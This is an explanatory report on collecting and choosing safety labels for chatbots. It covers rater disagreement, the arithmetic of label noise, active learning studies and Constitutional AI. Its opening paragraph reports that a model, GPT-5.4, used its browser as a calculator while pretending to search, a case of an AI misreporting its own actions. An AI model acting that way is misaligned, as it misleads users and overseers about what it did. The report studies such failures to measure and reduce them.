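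Developers can forecast how often a new model will fail in ordinary use by replaying real conversations with it, as Williams and colleagues did. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but they greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. The error appears to have come mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Even with a perfect set-up, replaying a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

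## Rater disagreement and how many labels each item needs

Two raters often label the same chatbot answer differently. A developer can then buy more labels for that answer or spend the money on new prompts. The better choice depends partly on why the raters disagree.

### Slips, vague rules and different values

Some disagreement comes from slips, such as when a rater misreads a sentence, clicks the wrong button or loses concentration after hours of unpleasant text. Different raters' slips are mostly unrelated, so collecting more labels tends to cancel them out.

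A vague policy causes disagreement that more labels can't remove. Suppose the policy forbids "dangerous medical advice" and the model states the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One rater thinks the policy covers all doses, and another thinks it covers only wrong ones. A hundred more labels would only show how many raters read the policy each way, so the developer should rewrite it before collecting more.

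Coyne (2026) suggests in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that raters may disagree so often partly because their instructions don't make clear whose standards to apply. For example, OpenAI told raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That doesn't tell a rater whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own.

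People can also read a rule the same way and still disagree because their values differ, for example about whether a joke about religion is offensive. More raters give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but they don't reduce the disagreement. In simulations, *KαLOS finds Consensus*, a 2026 paper on labelling images, found that its agreement score rose as raters were added, with little gain beyond six to eight, but stayed noticeably lower when the raters were split between two sizeable groups with different conventions.

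A developer can estimate the share of slips by giving raters some of the same items again a few weeks later. Raters who slipped will often change their label, while those who read the rule differently or have different values usually won't. Asking raters for a one-line reason helps to distinguish a different reading of the rule from a difference in values.

### What the labels are meant to represent

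Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of combining their labels:

| Role of the labels | Whom to hire | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | A single verdict is usually enough |
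| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Record the share of raters who chose each label |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | Whatever is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

For the first two roles, one well-chosen rater per item may be enough, with a second to catch mistakes. Representing a population takes far more raters. If the public is evenly split on an answer, an estimate from five random raters has a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points, and 100 raters reduce it to about 10. A group that makes up a tenth of the population will be missing from 59% of five-person panels, and a panel needs 29 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. *Who and What?* (2026), a study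 of why labels vary, also notes that a representative pool needs many raters per item, and warns that the cost could shut out research groups with little money.

Coyne mainly advises splitting the labelling by type of question. People who know about medicine should judge whether a drug dose is correct. Whether a chatbot should repeat offensive words from a popular song depends on what the community thinks. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, Coyne recommends giving a representative group some authority over the answer. The right number of raters per item will therefore vary within one collection.

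Mixing the roles can waste money. A developer who pays for a representative panel and then removes everyone who disagrees with the staff loses the diversity it paid for. OpenAI also selected InstructGPT's raters partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, but this made sense because it openly wanted the model to reflect the researchers' preferences.

### How noisy are the labels?

Label noise depends heavily on the pair, which is why Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 agreed with raters on 94.3% of clearly different pairs but only 55.3% of near ties. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with a label chosen by mistake, so if such mistakes are random, they affected at most 5.7% of the labels on the clear pairs. The 55.3% agreement on near ties is harder to interpret, because either the raters or the reward model could have been close to guessing.

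In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) calculated how the gap in quality between answers affects raters' accuracy. In their example, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either the spread in answer quality or the raters' ability to notice differences raises that to 77.8%.

They then trained reward models on prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using gold reward models in place of raters. With the number of comparisons fixed at 40,000, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, and performance fell as errors increased. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The performance of a simpler classifier, which learns to predict whether each answer won its comparison, fell less. In another test, they held the raters' simulated skill constant and used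 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The classifier did better throughout and improved more steadily with more data. A developer with noisy labels can therefore try a different training method before paying for more labels.

Label noise also hurts methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons. In *CompassDPO* (2026), the researchers randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Every method they tried got worse as that share rose. Standard direct preference optimisation was highly sensitive, while methods that allow for wrong labels were less affected.

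### The price of noise

Suppose answers that mention a helpline are safer in 55% of comparisons, and the reward model has to learn this from the labels. If a label counts as +1 when the answer with the helpline wins and −1 when it loses, the average with perfect labels is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

If raters reverse 30% of the labels, the helpline answer wins only 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of the time, and the average falls to 0.04. In general, an error rate of η multiplies the average by

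(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

The scatter of individual labels stays almost the same, because each one is still +1 or −1. Averaging n labels reduces that scatter in proportion to 1/√n. The pattern therefore stands out from the noise in proportion to (1 − 2η) × √n, and keeping this constant requires

labels needed = labels needed without errors / (1 − 2η)²

| Error rate | Multiple of labels needed | Labels equivalent to 10,000 perfect ones |
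|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 12,300 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 15,600 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 27,800 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 62,500 |
| 40% | 25 | 250,000 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reached the same factor by a different route. They proved that, for a version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for noise, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is at most of the order of

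1/(1 − 2η) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters to learn. Keeping this limit constant again makes n grow as 1/(1 − 2η)². It is an upper limit, so a real model may need fewer labels. The proof also assumes that errors are random and that the developer knows the error rate.

Using more careful raters, with an error rate of 20% instead of 30%, cuts the number of labels needed by more than half, so it is worth paying them up to 2.25 times as much per label.

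The developer can also save money by finding out which pairs cause the errors. Suppose the 30% average error rate comes from an equal mix of clear pairs, which have a 10% error rate, and near ties, where raters are guessing. If the developer drops the near ties, it needs 1.56 times the original number of labels, all on clear pairs. Only half the labels it buys will be on clear pairs, so it has to buy 3.1 times as many in total, instead of 6.25 times. This saving is a good reason to ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, as Meta did.

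Collecting more labels per item does not correct errors that raters share. If most raters prefer the longer refusal regardless of its content, more labels will only reinforce that preference in the model.

### One label or three?

A developer can also reduce errors by taking a majority vote. With three independent raters and an error rate of 30%, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

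3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Putting 0.216 into the formula gives 3.1 times as many items as with perfect labels. At three labels per item, that takes 9.3 times as many labels, compared with 6.25 times for single labels. If prompts and answers are free, single labels on more items cost less.

The result changes when each new item has a price. If an item costs r times as much as a label, the relative cost is 6.25 × (r + 1) with single labels and 3.1 × (r + 3) with three. The two are equal when r is about 0.97. This table gives the total cost in units of one label, for the same amount of learning as one perfect label:

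| Cost of an item, in labels | One label each | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 24.8 | 22.0 |

In the STAR red-teaming project, people spent about as long writing attacks as annotating the results, so a developer who buys new attacks may be close to the point where three labels per item are as good a use of money as one. A developer who reuses public prompts should usually buy one label per item. So should a developer with accurate raters, because at an error rate of 10%, three labels per item are worth buying only if obtaining an item costs at least about four times as much as labelling it once.

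A developer can get the same majority label for less money by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. At an error rate of 30%, the first two labels disagree on 42% of items, so the average item needs 2.42 labels instead of three. Repeat labelling then pays off once an item costs about 0.4 times as much as a label.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested repeat labelling on 12 datasets with decision trees, adding artificial errors to known labels. When 40% of the labels were wrong and an item cost three times as much as a label, taking the majority of five labels per item beat using single labels for the same money on 11 datasets and tied on the other. The formula above also gives a lower relative cost for five labels per item (60) than for one (100).

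But they found a case where the formula fails. On a dataset about mushrooms, with the same error rate and free items, adding labels to 100 existing examples worked better than labelling new ones. This is probably because decision trees divide the data into small groups and can fit the errors within each group, while the formula assumes that the model averages errors out. With an error rate of 20% and only 50 examples to relabel, labelling new examples worked better. A developer should compare the two options on a small batch before relying on the formula.

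Sheng and colleagues also tested ways to choose which items get extra labels. Choosing the items with the most evenly divided votes worked badly in the long run, because a few difficult items used up most of the labels. Items whose first labels all agreed on the wrong answer got no more labels. Even three matching labels have only a 77% chance of being correct if raters are right 60% of the time.

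The best method tested combined two measures of uncertainty, one from the votes so far and one from a model's predictions. With the same total number of labels, it raised average accuracy to 79.5%, from 73.7% when every item got an equal number.

### More prompts, more answers or more raters

Hou and colleagues' result supports using more prompts with fewer answers to each when training a reward model. Sun and colleagues got more from the same budget by comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same model to one prompt are often about equally good, so raters make more mistakes. Random pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and training on 40,000 of them produced better reward models. The gain was largest when answers to the same prompt were most alike. The gold reward models that supplied the labels could score any two answers on one scale, but people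 may find it much harder to say whether a poor answer about medicines is worse than a poor answer about fraud.

More answers per prompt can be useful in a test set. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) checked how well a reward model's test score predicts the quality of the chatbot it trains. With the number of simulated comparisons held constant, ranking more answers to each prompt improved the prediction for best-of-n sampling, although the benefit soon shrank on small budgets. Reinforcement learning showed no significant benefit.

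The best number of raters for a test set depends on what the developer wants to measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated two models, one that matched the raters' opinions and one that was somewhat worse. They then looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably tell the two apart:

| Test data | Comparing majority verdicts | Comparing the full spread of opinion |
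|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommending more items for measuring the majority view and more raters for measuring the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 labels per item can make comparisons between models more repeatable. But at 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight items, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but can't cover dozens of types of harm.

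A follow-up study suggests that one or two raters per item may be too few, even for majority verdicts. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels instead of generating them from a fitted formula. With this method, comparing majority verdicts took 5,000 labels on the chatbot conversations (40 per conversation) and 10,000 on the offensiveness data (100 per item).

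When they also accounted for one person labelling many items, the number of labels needed to compare majority verdicts on the toxicity data rose from 500 to 2,500. A strict rater who labels 1,000 comments is strict about all of them, so those labels contain less information than 1,000 labels from different people. A developer should therefore record who gave each label and limit how much of a test set any one person labels.

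*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used a few raters' labels to predict what the rest of a panel would say about the emotion in a piece of dialogue. Spreading a fixed budget across more items gave better predictions than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 settings tested, and the difference was significant in 14. The goal was to predict opinion across a whole collection, which is closer to training a reward model than to comparing two finished models.

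### When a majority vote is the mistake

Majority voting discards judgements that most raters don't share, whether they are mistakes or sincere minority views. If 30% of the public finds an answer degrading, most of a random group of three raters will call it degrading 21.6% of the time, which is also how often three raters who each make errors 30% of the time would reach a wrong majority. The minority view prevails 16.3% of the time with five raters and under 2% with 25, so buying more labels per item makes that view more likely to be lost.

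Suppose 30% of raters object to an answer, but the majority vote labels it "harmless". Coyne calls this majoritarian collapse when the minority's view ought to count. Outvoting the minority is acceptable if the labels are only meant to apply the developer's policy and the policy clearly allows the answer. If the labels are meant to describe the community's views, recording only "harmless" is an error because it leaves out the 30% who object.

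The minority may also know something the others don't. People targeted by a coded insult may recognise it when most raters see nothing wrong, and a nurse may be the only rater on a panel who notices a dangerous dose. If three raters are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, according to Sheng and colleagues' formula for unequal raters. The developer would do better to use only the best rater's labels.

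The simplest protection is to store every vote and train the reward model to predict the share of raters who object. Coyne also describes jury learning, a method that models each rater separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions.

A developer who needs a yes-or-no label can flag an answer even when fewer than half the raters object, but rater mistakes limit how low the threshold can go. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless answer by mistake. If one objection from ten raters is enough, the panel will wrongly flag 40% of harmless answers, and the model will learn to refuse too much. Requiring three objections cuts that to about 1%, but the panel then catches only 62% of the answers that 30% of the public objects to. A panel of 20 with a threshold of four catches 89% of those answers and wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless ones. Few developers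 could afford 20 raters for every item, so they should save such panels for subjects where groups are likely to disagree, such as ethnic slurs and religion.

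## Choosing which items to send to human raters

A chatbot can write far more answers than raters can read, and most of those answers would do little to improve a reward model if labelled. Active learning uses the model's predictions to pick the items most worth labelling. In one 2026 experiment with simulated raters, choosing comparisons this way and updating the model as the labels arrived cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of ten.

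### Uncertainty, diversity and expected information

The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which sends raters the items for which the model's predictions are least confident. For a classifier that estimates the chance that a message is harmful, these are the messages with scores near 50%.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how uncertainty sampling can go wrong with comparisons. A prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative, and the chatbot's answers include "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A good reward model gives each of these a 50% chance of winning, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. But the two answers mean the same thing, so the rater's choice is nearly random and the reward model learns nothing useful from it.

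Another pair of answers to the same prompt is "positive" and "Neutral." Suppose the developer has two reward models that fit the existing labels equally well. One gives "positive" a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%, so the average is again 50%. This time the label is useful, because if the rater picks "positive", the probability that the first reward model is the better one rises from 50% to 90%.

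Expected information measures this difference:

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an outcome with probability p.

| Pair of answers | First model | Second model | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." / "Positive sentiment." | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| "positive" / "Neutral." | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |

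The variance of the predictions is easier to calculate and ranks these pairs in the same order. It is zero for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

Items chosen together in a batch can also be redundant. If the 64 most informative pairs all depend on whether a neutral remark counts as positive, the first few labels will settle the question and the rest will add little. Diversity sampling reduces this redundancy by grouping similar items and taking some from each group. Used alone, it also selects items from groups the model already handles well, so developers sometimes combine it with uncertainty sampling.

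### Sixteen answers and 100 reward heads

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built expected information into the whole training process. Their chatbot was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and their algorithm repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot writes 16 answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicts the winner of every pair.
3. The algorithm sends the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions have the greatest variance.
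4. After 64 prompts, the algorithm updates the reward model and the chatbot, and the updated chatbot answers the next 64.

The reward heads are small networks that produce the scores. They all share one large network, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head's score is the sum of a fixed random part and a part learned from the labels. The learned parts make the heads agree on familiar kinds of answer, while the random parts tend to keep their scores different on unfamiliar ones.

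With earlier algorithms that updated the chatbot this frequently, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which it called an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

Instead of human raters, the researchers used a gold reward model to supply noisy labels. This model was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers measured how often it rated the trained chatbot's answers above the original chatbot's on 1,000 new prompts.

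A chatbot trained with the algorithm on fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected offline, where the original chatbot wrote all the answers. At $6 a label, the comparisons would cost less than $120,000 instead of $1.2 million. Earlier work on active selection reported twofold to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs?

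The tenfold saving combines two changes. Online collection, in which the chatbot keeps improving while the labels arrive, stops the comparisons from going out of date. Choosing informative pairs is a separate step. To distinguish them, Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

| Method | Who writes the answers | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original chatbot | At random |
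| Periodic | A chatbot retrained every 25,600 comparisons | At random |
| Online | A chatbot updated every 64 comparisons | At random from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | A chatbot updated every 64 comparisons | Greatest variance among 16 answers |

All three alternatives beat the offline method, and the information-directed one did best. The difference between the last two rows is the benefit of choosing pairs. The paper plots both curves but doesn't quantify that benefit, so a developer shouldn't credit the whole tenfold saving to active learning. The step from offline to online also involves more than fresh answers, because the online method trains the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers.

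Frequent updates are much easier with a simulated rater than with people. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, which would last six years with weekly deliveries like those Meta received for Llama 2. If 64 raters worked at the same time and each comparison took seven minutes, the labelling would take about 37 hours, plus the time to update the models between rounds. A developer would need raters on call and software that returns their choices immediately. Larger batches would be more practical, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving would remain.

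The √log M law assumes a fixed stock of answers and pairs chosen in advance, so it doesn't limit online collection, where each batch helps the chatbot write better answers for the next and earlier labels guide the choice of later pairs. The gain could therefore grow faster than √log M, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected with their method would match a billion collected offline. They fitted this curve to each method's results:

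w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the original chatbot after n comparisons, a is the number of comparisons at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

Setting the two curves equal shows that the matching number of offline comparisons grows as n raised to the power b_chosen / b_offline. Going from 20,000 to a million chosen comparisons is a 50-fold increase. Over the same range, the offline equivalent has to grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, which requires b_chosen to be about 2.2 times b_offline. The projection is very sensitive to that ratio:

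| b_chosen / b_offline | Offline equivalent of 1 million chosen comparisons | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 times |
| 2.2 | 1.1 billion | 1,100 times |

The researchers collected one comparison on each of their 200,000 training prompts. The projection therefore extends the curve for chosen pairs to at least five times the available data, and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

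The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. But when a prompt has one short correct answer and the original chatbot already gives it, the best possible result is a tie. If a tenth of prompts were like that, the win rate could not exceed 95%. A lower ceiling would change the projection, and if the offline curve levelled off early enough, no number of offline comparisons would be enough to match the other method.

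A huge saving in labels can also correspond to a modest difference in quality. If b_offline were 0.1, halving the share of comparisons that the chatbot loses would take 1,024 times as many offline labels. The measured tenfold saving is therefore much better evidence than the projected thousandfold one.

Even the tenfold figure is uncertain for safety data. The prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and the simulated rater applied one consistent set of preferences. The algorithm chose only between answers, and choosing prompts was left to future work. If a chatbot answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that any of its 16 answers will be harmful is only 1.6%, so the algorithm will usually have only safe answers to choose from. A developer can measure the saving on its own prompts by sending raters random pairs for half of them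 and algorithm-chosen pairs for the rest, then comparing the models trained on each half.

### Asking the rater only when the ensemble disagrees

The DeepMind algorithm sends every prompt to a human rater. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) lets the reward model label the prompts on which it seems reliable. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 20 answers, and each of the reward model's 20 heads votes for the best one. If the votes are widely split, a rater compares two of the answers; otherwise, the heads supply the label. AERO resets the threshold for a split vote with each batch of 128 prompts. The first eight batches all go to the rater because the untrained heads' votes carry little information.

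AERO uses the ensemble's labels to train only the chatbot. The reward heads learn only from the rater's labels, so they don't train on their own mistakes. AERO also drops pairs when the typical head gives both answers a similar chance of winning, which removes near-identical answers. For safety data, this rule might discard cases where the policy is unclear, so a developer should have someone read a sample of the dropped pairs.

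In three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 81,800 labels in total, compared with 192,000 for a standard online method that labels a pair for every prompt. It took about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67, mostly because it generated ten times as many answers. At $6 a label, the smaller number of labels would save about $661,000, while the extra 93 GPU-hours would cost $930 even at $10 each. A much larger chatbot would need far more computing, but the saving on labels would cover a large increase in computing costs.

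AERO generally had a higher win rate for the same number of labels. To test whether the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with a version that sent the same share of prompts to the rater at random. AERO did better in all three runs. In a separate test with a different judge, AERO did better than the other active methods on a small Qwen model, but the differences on the small Llama model were within the margin of error.

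The rater was again a reward model, this time one that gave perfectly consistent answers. Of the 6,381 ensemble labels the researchers checked against it, only 76.4% matched. Agreement among the heads is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, and a developer would probably want humans to check the ensemble's labels for dangerous requests.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Active learning has been used for longer to train safety classifiers, where the main difficulty is finding harmful examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an early moderation model. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

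Their system drew some messages from real traffic at random, some because they scored high for a type of undesired content, and some because their scores were close to 50%. It then adjusted the mix so that messages from a few large sources didn't dominate. The random messages kept part of the training data similar to real traffic.

The team compared this system with purely random sampling. Both began with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the current model scored 500,000 messages and the team had about 2,000 of them labelled. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

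| Type of content | Random sampling | Active learning | Cost per example found, at $1 a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | $1,111 at random, $54 with active learning |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | $3,333 at random, $149 with active learning |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | $182 at random, $16 with active learning |

The classifier also improved more in every category with active learning. The experiment doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed, because simply labelling high-scoring messages would also have found many more harmful ones.

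Markov and colleagues also used the model to find labels that needed checking. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the existing label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, raters relabelled all the flagged items.

### Google's unsafe advertisements

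More recently, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), from Google, reports a far larger reduction, from 100,000 training labels to fewer than 500, on two tasks that involved recognising unsafe advertisements.

Their method selects items for both uncertainty and diversity. A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements, for example as clickbait or harmless. The system groups the advertisements within each label and finds where clickbait groups overlap with harmless ones. From these overlaps, it picks the most similar pairs with opposite labels and sends them to experts, giving priority to pairs that cover more of the collection. Testing is half of the purpose, so the team randomly divides the experts' labels into a set for fine-tuning the model and a set for evaluating it, then repeats the process.

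The table shows how well each model agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two experts had a kappa of 0.81 with each other on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

| Task | Model size | 100,000 crowdsourced labels | 250–450 chosen expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 |
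| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a good deal, while the smaller one did about as well with either dataset. These experiments reduced the amount of data by a factor of 220 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

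The experiment changed the quality of the labels as well as the choice of items. The crowdsourced labels had kappas of only 0.59 and 0.41 with the experts' labels, and Krause and Chang say the method needs labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. They don't report results for a model trained on 450 randomly chosen items labelled by experts, which would show how much the selection itself helped. As with Less is Safer, the small dataset also had a different mix, with about 40% of its examples unsafe, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced ones.

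The saving in money is much smaller than the saving in labels. For the easier task, two experts rated each of about 400 training items and 250 test items, for a total of 1,300 judgements. 100,000 crowdsourced labels cost $11,000 at the 11 cents per short text that Google Cloud charged in the earlier example. The experts would cost the same if each judgement cost about $8.50, which pays for under five minutes of work at $110 an hour.

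*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing examples that models disagree about helps a classifier detect unsafe images. Each time the classifier judged an image, it looked up the four most similar examples, rather than being trained on them. It missed 41% of unsafe images with only a written policy, 30% with 350 ordinary examples to draw on, and 25% with 50 examples that models had disagreed about. The margins of error for the last two results overlap slightly, and the test used only images that an older model had got wrong. Models also labelled the examples, so the study is better evidence for this method of selection than for any particular number of human labels.

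### Risks of letting the model choose

Uncertainty sampling misses messages that the model is confidently wrong about. Early versions of OpenAI's moderation model classed the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, so the phrase's score would have been far from the 50% that uncertainty sampling targets. Labelling high-scoring messages can catch false alarms like this one. Harmful messages with very low scores are harder to catch, because only the randomly chosen part of the sample can include them.

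That random share may be too small to catch rare failures. Suppose a coded request for drugs appears in one message in 10,000 and the classifier scores it as harmless. If 200 of the 2,000 messages labelled in each round are chosen at random, there is about a 2% chance each round that they include an example. An ensemble doesn't solve the problem when all its heads share one network and the same training data, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. A developer also needs reports from users and red-teamers who look for new types of failure.

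Uncertain items aren't always important either. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, give the example of an agent learning to navigate around an obstacle. Choosing what to label by uncertainty alone can use up labels on places far from any good route. Their method favours uncertain places from which the agent can reach promising ones, and with few labels it performed nearly as well as full labelling. They did not test it on safety data, but a developer could similarly give more weight to uncertain requests that are common or could lead to serious harm.

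Like red-team data, a selected set gives biased estimates of failure rates. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that active learning deliberately shifts the labelled data towards the limits of the current model's abilities. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages. Raters label all of those and find 400 harmful, then label a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find one. The labelled set is 20% harmful, but each message in the random sample represents 99 messages, so the estimate for all traffic is

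(400 + 1 × 99) / 100,000 ≈ 0.5%

This correction works only if the developer knows each message's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. It can also be imprecise. The random sample contained one harmful message, which gives an estimate that the classifier misses 20% of all harmful messages. The estimate would have been 0% with none and 33% with two. Krause and Chang tested their models on advertisements chosen for their difficulty, so their scores don't show how well the models would do on ordinary ones.

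Selected items may need more raters than ordinary ones. In the image study, two experts disagreed on 24 of 100 selected images and 17 of 100 ordinary ones. The difference could be due to chance, but a developer should check for it before assuming every label will cost the same.

Data chosen for one model may not suit the next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested one set of examples with three classifiers. Given only the written policy, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 73% of unsafe images. Adding the examples cut this to 52% for Gemma 4, but only to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an older set of models chose and labelled the examples, the share Gemini 3 Flash missed fell only from 41.3% to 40.5%. A developer who expects to replace its model within a year should therefore value a label on a chosen item partly by how much it will help the replacement. It should also keep buying some labels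 for randomly selected items, since that selection doesn't depend on the old model's weaknesses.

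## Replacing human labels with written rules and model labels

Choosing items carefully reduces the number that people label, but a person still has to judge each item chosen. With AI feedback, a model applies the developer's written rules and labels each item, usually for less than a cent. The developer still needs people to write the rules, supply examples and check the labels.

### How a written policy becomes a label

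The method comes from Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human harmlessness comparisons with a list of 16 principles. It has five steps:

1. The developer writes the policy as short principles, such as a request to pick the answer that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give.
2. People or models write prompts that test the policy.
3. A chatbot writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt.
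4. Another model, the labeller, reads the prompt, both answers and one principle, and chooses between A and B.
5. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, as with human comparisons.

The label can be a probability instead of a plain choice between A and B. If the labeller gives "A" a 60% chance of being the next word and "B" a 20% chance, scaling the two to add up to 100% gives 75% and 25%. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on plain choices. When the labeller reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

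Anthropic also used principles to produce demonstrations. A chatbot answered a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. It criticised and rewrote its answer four times, though the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewrites before starting the comparisons.

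The project used no human harmlessness labels for training, but it still relied on a good deal of human work. The final reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. People also wrote 42,496 of the attack prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. Raters made another 18,409 comparisons to test 24 versions of the chatbots.

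Raters found the new chatbot less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness comparisons, at the same level of helpfulness. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because these raters had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, and the raters behind the older data did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions rather than the change of labeller. Too much training could also over-optimise the new chatbot, so that it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most attacks.

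*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) tested how short the policy could be. A chatbot trained on little more than "do what's best for humanity" was almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular types of harm.

Companies now use written rules at several stages. Anthropic used them to generate the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the developer's policy as input each time it classifies a text, so the developer can change the policy without collecting new training labels. People are still involved in the process, as Anthropic's 2026 system card shows.

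### What detailed definitions change

Most published harm categories are defined in only one or two sentences, which leaves many cases open. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe the much longer definitions they wrote at Cisco. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long, with required elements, decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. It also requires separate labels for intent and content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the conversation contains harmful intent but no harmful content.

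To find gaps in a definition, researchers gave it to models from different companies and looked at the conversations on which the models disagreed. An AI system traced each disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafted a correction, which a person accepted, changed or rejected.

They then compared short and detailed definitions on real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how often a second model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations:

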